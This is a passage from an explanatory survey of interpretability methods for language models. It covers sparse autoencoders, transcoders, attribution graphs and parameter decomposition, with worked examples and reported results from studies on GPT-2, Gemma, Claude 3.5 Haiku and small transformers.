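Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, taken from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and others to technical ideas such as rings in algebra. In smaller experiments, the reconstruction error fell in a regular way as they added latents, but larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error. Curves that levelled off above zero fitted the results better, so some error may remain however large the dictionary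 is. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that no sparse dictionary would capture.

The GPT-4 dictionary fell far short of fully describing the model. When its reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The more common measure compares this loss in performance with the loss from deleting the activations altogether. On that measure, where 100% means no loss, the reconstruction scored 98.2%. Many latents, especially in GPT-4, responded to more than one thing when the researchers looked at random activations rather than the strongest. They thought better techniques and larger dictionaries might fix this.

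A lower reconstruction error for a given number of active latents is also not always a sign of progress. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could assign a separate latent to every possible activation vector. It would then reconstruct each vector perfectly with one active latent, without explaining anything about it.

Few researchers outside large companies could afford to train SAEs for every layer of a model, so *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released a free collection of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. Google released Gemma Scope 2 in 2025. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Besides SAEs, it includes transcoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input.

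## The view that a layer's computation must be separated, not only its activations

An SAE lists the features present at one place in a network, but it does not show how the network computed them or what later layers do with them. Suppose one dictionary, trained on the input of an MLP layer, has a latent for Polish surnames. On one text, deleting that latent turns off a latent in a second dictionary, trained on the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an experiment on one text cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the second latent, or whether it stays off on some texts with Polish surnames.

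The difficulty comes from the neurons in between, because an SAE direction is usually a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. For example, a neuron might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(u - v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are the activations of two earlier latents. When $u = 3$, raising $u$ by 1 raises the neuron's output by 1 if $v = 0$, but has no effect if $v = 5$, because the neuron stays off. With thousands of such neurons, no single number describes how strongly one latent affects another. Averaging over many texts gives a number, but it doesn't show the effect on any particular text.

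### Transcoders

A transcoder is a substitute for the MLP layer, with many more units, of which only a few are active at once. It takes the layer's input $x$ and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat y = b_d + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

$$L = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat y\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

This loss is almost the same as an SAE's, except that a transcoder has to compute the layer's output from its input, while an SAE trained on the output is given the vector it has to rebuild.

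Layers communicate by adding vectors to the residual stream, so latent $i$ of an earlier transcoder affects latent $j$ of a later one directly by the amount

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $e_j$ is the encoder direction of latent $j$. The activation $z_i$ depends on the text. The dot product consists only of weights and is the same for every text.

In an example with invented numbers, a later latent for surnames has encoder direction $(1, 0.5)$ and offset $-1$, and three earlier latents write to the residual stream.

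| Earlier latent | Decoder direction | Fixed weight | Text 1: activation → effect | Text 2: activation → effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish surnames | (2, 0) | 2 | 3 → 6 | 0 → 0 |
| English surnames | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 3 |
| Semicolons | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 2 → −1 | 2 → −1 |
| Sum, with the offset | | | 4 | 1 |

The column of fixed weights shows, without any experiment, that English surnames also excite the later latent, though somewhat less than Polish ones do. The nonlinearity, a ReLU, now acts only on the final sum, which it would set to zero if negative.

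Dunefsky and colleagues found much the same connections in GPT-2 small. To test the method, they picked latents at random and tried to work out what each one responds to without looking at any text. For one latent in the ninth of the model's twelve layers, they traced the largest contributions back to first-layer latents. They then interpreted those first-layer latents from the weights alone, by multiplying each encoder direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The contributions came from a semicolon at the current position, a year such as 1973 just before it, a surname before that and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in bracketed citations, and the text that activated it contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". First-layer latents mostly stand for single tokens, so tracing back to them reveals much of the text. In six of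 the studies, the researchers did not use that information.

### Do transcoders cost accuracy?

Comparisons of transcoders with SAEs conflict. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced one MLP layer at a time in three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With the same number of active latents, transcoders raised the model's loss as much as SAEs or less, and their advantage seemed to grow in larger models. In a blinded evaluation, 41 of 50 transcoder latents were rated interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE latents. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

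Lieberum and colleagues found the reverse on Gemma 2 2B, where transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs did at the same sparsity. They did not know why. Gemma's MLP layers are designed differently from GPT-2's, JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders, and one of the two implementations may contain an error. The earlier comparison also used no method for preventing dead latents.

Later work tends to favour transcoders, though not conclusively. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network built so that its MLP output is a sum of known vectors, one for each active neuron. On this network, a transcoder had 3.8 times less error than an SAE, and its directions were closer to the true ones. But this test favours transcoders because the network already has the form of one. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that earlier researchers preferred transcoders partly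 because they change the model's predictions less at a similar reconstruction error.

A small loss of accuracy might be worth accepting in return for fixed connections. SAEs can also provide some of the benefit. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, with an extra loss term that makes each output latent depend on few input latents. This method identifies which input latents contribute to each output latent, whereas a transcoder latent indicates only that the layer computes something related to a concept.

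### Sparse feature circuits

Another approach is to keep ordinary SAEs and measure the effects of their latents by intervention. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, attached SAEs to every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and looked for the latents responsible for subject-verb agreement. For example, one can measure a latent's effect by running the model on "The teacher", overwriting the latent with its value from "The teachers", and measuring the change in the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".

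Running the model once per latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the change from the slope of $m$:

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\big(a_{\text{teachers}} - a_{\text{teacher}}\big)$$

One backward pass gives the slope for every latent. They averaged the slope over several points between the two values to improve accuracy. The latents with large effects make up the circuit.

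The SAEs missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues kept this remainder by writing each activation vector as $h = \hat h + \epsilon$ and including the error $\epsilon$ as a node of the circuit, alongside the latents.

They then fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained, a score they call faithfulness. It is 1 for the whole model and 0 when every node is fixed. Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to preserve half.

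The contrast is smaller than it looks. An error node is a whole vector that nobody can interpret, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot be compared fairly with a single neuron. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance collapsed, though removing those from the MLP and attention layers did less harm. *RelP* (2025), which estimates the effects more efficiently, found the same pattern with the same SAEs. Besides MLP neurons, the "neurons" in the comparison included single coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes have no special meaning. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) cites later work in which circuits over MLP activations were as sparse as those built from SAEs.

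A circuit small enough to read may also leave out most of the behaviour. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues annotated a circuit of 86 nodes by hand. Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, some detect the start of the clause about the managers, and others promote the matching verb form. This sensibly explains how the model could get the verb right, but the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21.

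### One latent for several layers

Dictionaries trained separately on each layer tend to find the same feature again and again, because the residual stream carries it forward and later layers strengthen it. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on activations from several places at once. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each place, so one latent can describe a feature that persists through many layers. (Researchers also use crosscoders to compare two models.)

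A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to computation. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. If $z^{k}$ are the latents that read at layer $k$, the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_d^{\,k \to \ell}\, z^{k}$$

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the steps this removes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps in which every latent stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed all of them into the first layer. This simpler picture may be wrong, though, because the separate transcoders also had latents for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthened each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the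 cross-layer version hides it.

Cross-layer transcoders need many parameters, since every latent needs a direction for each layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues trained one with 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, and one with 10 million on a small 18-layer model. When the 10 million latents replaced every MLP in the small model at once, its most likely next token stayed the same in half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that the original model could easily predict.

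### Building an attribution graph

A substitute that matches half of the original model's next tokens is too inaccurate to explain what that model does. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute for one prompt at a time and produce an attribution graph, a diagram of how latents contributed to one output. Dunefsky and colleagues had already traced latents backwards in this way, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also built graphs from linear connections in GPT-2 small.

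Researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token position takes from every earlier one. They then freeze these patterns and the scaling factors the model uses to normalise its activations. With both fixed, only multiplication and addition remain between one latent and the next.

The cross-layer transcoder then replaces the MLP layers. At each layer and position, an error node adds the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. These corrections guarantee that the substitute reproduces the model's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right.

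The graph's nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the most likely outputs. An edge between two latents equals the earlier latent's activation multiplied by a weight, as in the surname example, except that the weight now includes routes through the frozen attention heads. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so researchers cannot trace an influence back past them.

About a hundred latents are active at each position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. So the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those leading into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

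$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the output receives 0.7 of its input from a latent and 0.3 from an error node, and the latent receives half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The token's influence on the output is $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, and the two error nodes have a combined influence of $0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65$. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, typically a tenth of the total. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 55 nodes was still readable.

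The same calculation gives the graph's replacement score, which is the share of influence that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens to the output through latents. In the example, it is 0.35. Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate transcoders for each layer. On a measure that gives credit for partly explained paths, the two scored almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. The cross-layer design thus seems to help mainly by keeping more paths complete, because shorter paths have fewer points where an error node can interrupt them. Even so, about two fifths of the influence in the cross-layer transcoder's graph started at error nodes.

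### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it might have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

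The researchers sorted the latents in the graph into groups by hand. Latents for Dallas excited a group for Texas. The word "capital" excited a group that makes the model name a capital. Both groups then excited latents that promote "Austin". Dallas also connected directly to Austin, so the two-step route and the shortcut operated in parallel.

A graph describes the substitute model, so it has to be tested in the original. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups of latents before running this test. When they set the Dallas latents to negative values, the Texas latents weakened, the latents for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

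In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They identified the California latents active on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas latents in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer. Replacing Texas with places that are not US states also worked, but sometimes required a stronger intervention.

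Some of the effects on other latents follow automatically from how the interventions work, so Lindsey and colleagues rely mainly on changes in the model's output. These changes are good evidence that a Texas step exists, but much weaker evidence about whether the graph's other connections are all correct.

### How far the graphs can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and each covers only a small part of the model's computation on its prompt.

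Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more broadly. The influence between two latents in a graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of deleting the earlier one in the original model. They also made the same change in the original model and in the corrected substitute. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew with each further layer, so claims about two nearby latents are safer than claims about a long chain.

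Error nodes sometimes hide everything of interest. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but they could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The graphs also show only active latents, although some outputs depend on a latent being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, latents for "can't answer" are active by default and familiar names suppress them. Researchers can find this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but they have to think of the comparison first.

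The fixed weights between latents, which were the original reason for using transcoders, are also hard to use at this scale. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so their directions overlap, and two latents that are never active together can have a large weight between them. Many of the strongest connections of a latent for naming games led to unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues corrected for this by taking into account how often latents are active together. If $V_{ij}$ is the fixed weight from latent $i$ to latent $j$, the adjusted weight is

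$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}$$

This removed many meaningless connections. But if one latent consistently prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, and the adjusted weight is zero even if the connection is important. The adjusted weight also depends on the texts used to calculate the averages, so it is no longer a property of the weights alone.

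### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing attention leaves a large gap in what the graph explains. For example, the model continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show the more interesting part, which is why an attention head attended to "Sally" rather than to some other word. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that this makes the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

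Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions by multiplying the residual stream at one position, a fixed matrix $W$ and the residual stream at the other. If both residual streams are sums of latents, the score is a sum over pairs of latents:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \,\big(v_i^\top W\, v_j\big) + \text{offset and error terms}$$

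Here $a_i$ are the latents at the query position, $b_j$ are the latents at the key position, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions. The largest terms show which pairs of latents contributed most to the head's attention between the two positions.

In the example, the relevant heads attended to the word "Sally" because of a latent there for "name of an aunt or uncle". When the researchers removed this latent from those heads' calculation, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

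Unexpectedly, the method also showed that when the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends if the colour and the fruit match, and another if they do not. The model did not seem to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with "yellow". Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads appeared to check whether $18 + 5 = 23$.

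Information can pass between two distant layers through an enormous number of chains of attention heads, and Kamath and colleagues needed to know which heads had carried each edge. They went back to SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. The drawback is that the connections through MLP layers are no longer linear, a problem that transcoders had solved. Kamath and colleagues had tried options closer to transcoders, but reconstruction errors built up until error nodes dominated the graph. The method also explains each attention score separately, although a head's attention depends on how the scores at all positions compare.

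*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, presented at the 2026 ICML conference, uses a method called ACC++ that looks directly for the few directions in the activations that caused a head to attend to a given token. The method uses no substitutes and needs only one run of the model.

### Cheaper graphs

Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million latents for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, reduced the computation needed by starting from dictionaries already trained on single layers and skipping latents that duplicated one from an earlier layer. They still released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For the larger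 ones, they provided transcoders for each layer and crosscoders that cover four layers. Some of these transcoders have an additional linear path from input to output, which leaves the latents free to represent what a linear map cannot.

Researchers who use existing dictionaries do not have to pay to train them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for building attribution graphs on open models, with an interface hosted by Neuronpedia. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since published replications and extensions there.

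Once a graph has suggested a mechanism, simpler tools may be enough to look for it elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, latents for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the line ending in that word. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar planning in 23 open models. Its method needed no dictionary, only steering with the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues expect graphs to be used to suggest mechanisms and simpler tools to test them, because they think guessing the right mechanism is usually harder than testing it.

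Researchers may even be able to build the graphs without training a substitute. Ameisen and colleagues expected useful results from applying the same steps to raw neurons, although neurons did worse than transcoders on all their measures. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* concludes that many transcoder latents are effectively neurons.

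## The view that the weights themselves should be decomposed

Even when the features have been identified correctly, the weights between them can be misleading, because feature directions overlap and the weight between two features includes contributions that come only from this overlap. Some researchers conclude that the weights need to be decomposed as much as the activations do.

The fixed weights between transcoder latents, $d_i \cdot e_j$, are examples of virtual weights. They are "virtual" because the network stores only the matrices that produce them when multiplied.

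Take the three features in a plane again, with directions 120 degrees apart, and suppose the network only has to copy each one. The ideal weights are on the left and the virtual weights on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The negative entries in the right-hand matrix are a by-product of fitting three features into two dimensions. Researchers at Anthropic call them interference weights. Anyone reading the matrix as a circuit diagram would wrongly conclude that each feature suppresses the other two.

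### Interference in a toy model

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reinterpreted the toy model of superposition as a circuit that copies features through a narrow space. They considered two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it does not increase the loss.

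They trained two models with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starts. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared two one-layer language models, which suggests that real models have interference weights too.

In this toy model, one could ignore the small weights. But for the base64 latent in the one-layer language model, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so size alone is a poor guide to which weights matter. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap with another toy model, which has 128 features in 16 dimensions and computes a more complicated function than copying. They suspect that interference is the main obstacle to describing a network's circuits in general, rather than on one prompt at a time. Avoiding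 interference was a large part of why they developed attribution graphs.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness in a one-layer transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, about 331 million in total, which is over a hundred times the number of parameters in the model.

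In one of their examples, the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

They gave each weight two scores. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

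$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists how much the weight adds to each token's score on a given input, and the variance uses the model's predicted probabilities $p$. If the weight affects only one token, with predicted probability $q$, this becomes $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[a^2 q(1-q)]$. Suppose one weight adds 3 to the score of a token whose probability is one in a million, and another adds 1 to a token whose probability is 0.2. The first has an effectiveness of about 0.0000045 and the second 0.08. A large weight can have almost no effect if other paths have already made its token very unlikely.

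This happened to "utions", whose weight was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does.

The size of a weight was sometimes a good guide to its importance. A latent for Chinese text had its largest weights on the tokens that Chinese characters begin with, and these weights were helpful. But for a latent that responds to French word endings, the largest weights were for Arabic script. Another latent responds to line breaks in code, but its largest inputs came from token positions and were nearly cancelled by other inputs arriving through attention. The inputs that mattered were negative weights from other kinds of white space, which kept the latent from activating on them.

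In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Weights of intermediate effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

Far too many weights still remain to read. In a larger random sample, nearly half the weights had positive average helpfulness. Counting only those with a statistically clear benefit still leaves tens of millions in a very small model. An estimated 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the benefit, ignoring how weights interact when several are removed, but that is still about 8 million weights, more than the model has parameters. Turner and colleagues think the problem lies in the units and that a better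 way of scoring weights would not help much. The same model might have few connections if it were described in different units.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for new units in the weights. Shi and colleagues treat it as a family of its own, separate from dictionaries and transcoders. A transcoder is wider than the layer it replaces and often uses a different nonlinearity, so it may compute the right output in a way the original layer could not. Parameter decomposition keeps the network's architecture and writes its weights $\theta$ as a sum:

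$$\theta = \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots + \theta_C$$

Each component is a set of weights with the same shape as the whole network, and most of those weights are zero if the decomposition is good. The components should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input. Lee Sharkey, one of the method's developers, compares the decomposition to unmerging a model, as if the network had begun as many specialised parts (*Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, The Cognitive Revolution).

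Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), introduced in 2025, turns these requirements into a loss with three terms:

$$L = \Big\|\theta - \sum_c \theta_c\Big\|^2 + \beta\, D\Big(f(x \mid \theta),\; f\big(x \mid \textstyle\sum_{c \in S(x)} \theta_c\big)\Big) + \alpha \sum_{c \in S(x)} \sum_m \sigma_{c,m}^{\,p}$$

The first term makes the components add up to the original weights. The second compares the network's output on input $x$ with its output using only the selected components $S(x)$. The third penalises complex components. The $\sigma_{c,m}$ are the singular values of a component's matrices, and a matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values. A matrix of rank one responds to a single input direction and produces output along a single direction. Because $p$ is below 1, the penalty is smaller when a component's strength is concentrated in one singular value than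 when it is spread over several. With $p = \tfrac12$, one singular value of 2 gives a penalty of about 1.4, while two singular values of 1 give a penalty of 2.

APD starts each training step by running the original network on a batch of inputs and calculating the gradient of its outputs with respect to its weights. It multiplies this gradient by each component to estimate how much that component contributed to the output. It then runs the network again with only the components that have the largest estimates, and adjusts all the components to reduce the loss.

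APD works on toy models but is hard to scale. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, so 10,000 components of a network with 67 million parameters would require storing 670 billion numbers. The gradient can also give a wrong estimate of what would happen if a component were removed.

### Random and adversarial ablation

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) addresses both problems. It splits each weight matrix separately into subcomponents of rank one:

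$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Here $v_c$ is the direction that subcomponent $c$ reads and $u_c$ is the direction it writes. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers to specify, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

SPD also replaces the gradient estimate with actual ablations. A second neural network predicts a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every token. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

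$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays on. One with importance 0 may be on, off or anywhere in between, and the output should stay the same in every case. A further penalty keeps the importances low.

The random masks prevent a kind of cheating. Suppose a layer doubles two features, so that $W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$. The natural subcomponents are

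$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input $(1, 0)$, only $A$ matters, because $B$ contributes zero whatever its mask. On $(1, 1)$, both are needed. Now add a subcomponent for the combination, and another that cancels it so that the total is still $W$:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = -C$$

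On $(1, 1)$, $C$ alone gives the correct output, $(2, 2)$. This version needs only one subcomponent on each input, so it looks sparser, although the network has no separate mechanism for the combination. But random masks can also turn $A$ fully on while $B$ and $D$ are off, which changes the output to $(4, 2)$. Keeping the output correct requires marking the extra subcomponents as important too, which removes the advantage of having them.

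Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that random masks were not strict enough for language models, because they rarely produced the worst combinations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a second set of masks, which an optimiser adjusts to do as much damage as possible, and trains the decomposition to withstand them. The optimiser can change only subcomponents that the importance network has marked as less than fully important.

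VPD also discourages a subcomponent from serving two unrelated purposes, which even a rank-one matrix can do. It adds a penalty of about $n \log_2(1 + n)$ for each subcomponent needed on $n$ tokens. A subcomponent needed on 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970, while two needed on 500 tokens each add about 8,970 in total, so splitting it lowers the penalty.

### VPD on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues, from the company Goodfire and the research programme MATS, applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on text from the Pile. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. On average, 205 of these had an importance above zero at each token.

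Many of the others were never used. The researchers found roughly 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents that were active at least once in a million tokens, and the number hardly changed when they allowed half, twice or four times as many subcomponents in total. The number of live transcoder latents, by contrast, grew with the size of the dictionary. A looser threshold gives about 10,000 live subcomponents for the main run.

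The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 when it ran only on subcomponents with an importance above zero. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. This is a considerable drop in ability, but it comes from simplifying every layer at once. The GPT-4 dictionary replaced the activations at just one place and scored 10% on a similar measure, though the two models are too different for a close comparison.

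When VPD and transcoders each replaced all the MLP layers, VPD also harmed the model's performance less for the same number of active units. Part of this advantage came from training VPD on the model's output, since transcoders are not normally trained that way. Transcoders that were trained on the output could beat VPD under their training conditions but did much worse when the conditions changed. For example, a transcoder trained on clean inputs did badly when its inputs contained errors from transcoders in earlier layers. VPD's results were about the same across these conditions.

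The clearest advantage of decomposing weights is that it treats attention like any other set of weights. One subcomponent in the second layer's query matrix is important on verbs such as "is" and "seems", mostly when "it" or "there" comes before them. A subcomponent in the key matrix responds to "it". Together they make the model attend from the verb back to "it", mainly through one attention head and partly through another. Another pair is active on nearly every token and directs attention to recent tokens through several heads. Researchers who study one head at a time would see only part of either mechanism.

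### Six subcomponents that were not enough

Bushnaq and colleagues also built attribution graphs from subcomponents. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. One path in the graph starts at "princess", passes through the first MLP layer and reaches the position of "lost" through the last attention layer. When they removed the last subcomponent on this path, the model's top prediction changed to "his". A second path starts at "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. One subcomponent on the first path responds to scientific text as well as female names, so its label is imprecise.

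The researchers then looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce "her" and found a set of six. With everything else turned off, these six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. They also worked for "The lady lost". These results might suggest that the rest of the network is irrelevant to this prediction.

But when an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents can produce the answer, but they can't suppress the parts of the network that favour other answers. A graph pruned with the adversary taken into account had 150 subcomponents, and the probability then fell only to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits, which tested a small set of parts with everything else removed. If they are right, many published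 circuits are sufficient for a behaviour but leave out much of what the network does to produce it.

They also used the decomposition to edit the model. They chose a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons and changed its output direction so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. This worked, but LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, achieved the same with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. With only ten examples, LoRA did more damage on general text than the manual edit did. The researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy case. A later hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuned individual subcomponents of the same model. Results improved when its author trained only the subcomponent whose label mentioned German and nothing else.

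### Objections to parameter decomposition

The model is tiny by current standards. VPD's developers described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in their announcement, carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). The computation required is a reason for caution. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The developers expect larger models to need a larger network. They suggest decomposing a model only on the kind of text one cares about, which might take much less computation.

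Another difficulty is that a subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, while a mechanism may involve several. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents by looking for the shortest description of which ones are needed. Grouping two subcomponents saves one entry in the description when both are needed, but includes an unneeded subcomponent when only one is. The method compares importances only at the same token, so it would miss a query and a key that work together from different positions. The researchers reply that most subcomponents made sense individually, and they seldom used the groups. That is a reasonable reply if the aim is to label parts, but it doesn't settle which parts form one mechanism.

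The adversarial tests raise a more serious doubt, because the method's central claim is that unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any combination. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore nearly destroys the model.

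Bushnaq and colleagues answer that a good decomposition should not withstand every attack. Suppose 100 inactive subcomponents each add a little interference to an output, half of them $+0.01$ and half $-0.01$. With all of them on, the interference cancels. Random masks typically leave an error of about 0.03, but an adversary that keeps only the positive ones produces an error of 0.5. No one would call these subcomponents important for that reason. On this view, a decomposition should be judged by whether it withstands the ablations that people would actually make. The point is fair, but they do not know how much robustness is enough, and they think their decomposition should have more.

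It is also unclear whether weights in superposition add up in the way the method assumes. In an example from Olah and colleagues, two features share one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, since $2h = 2f_1 - 2f_2$. If each feature had its own component with a weight of 2, the weights would sum to 4, not 2. One could treat the shared weight as a single component, but Olah and colleagues find that less natural when two mechanisms share only some of their weights.

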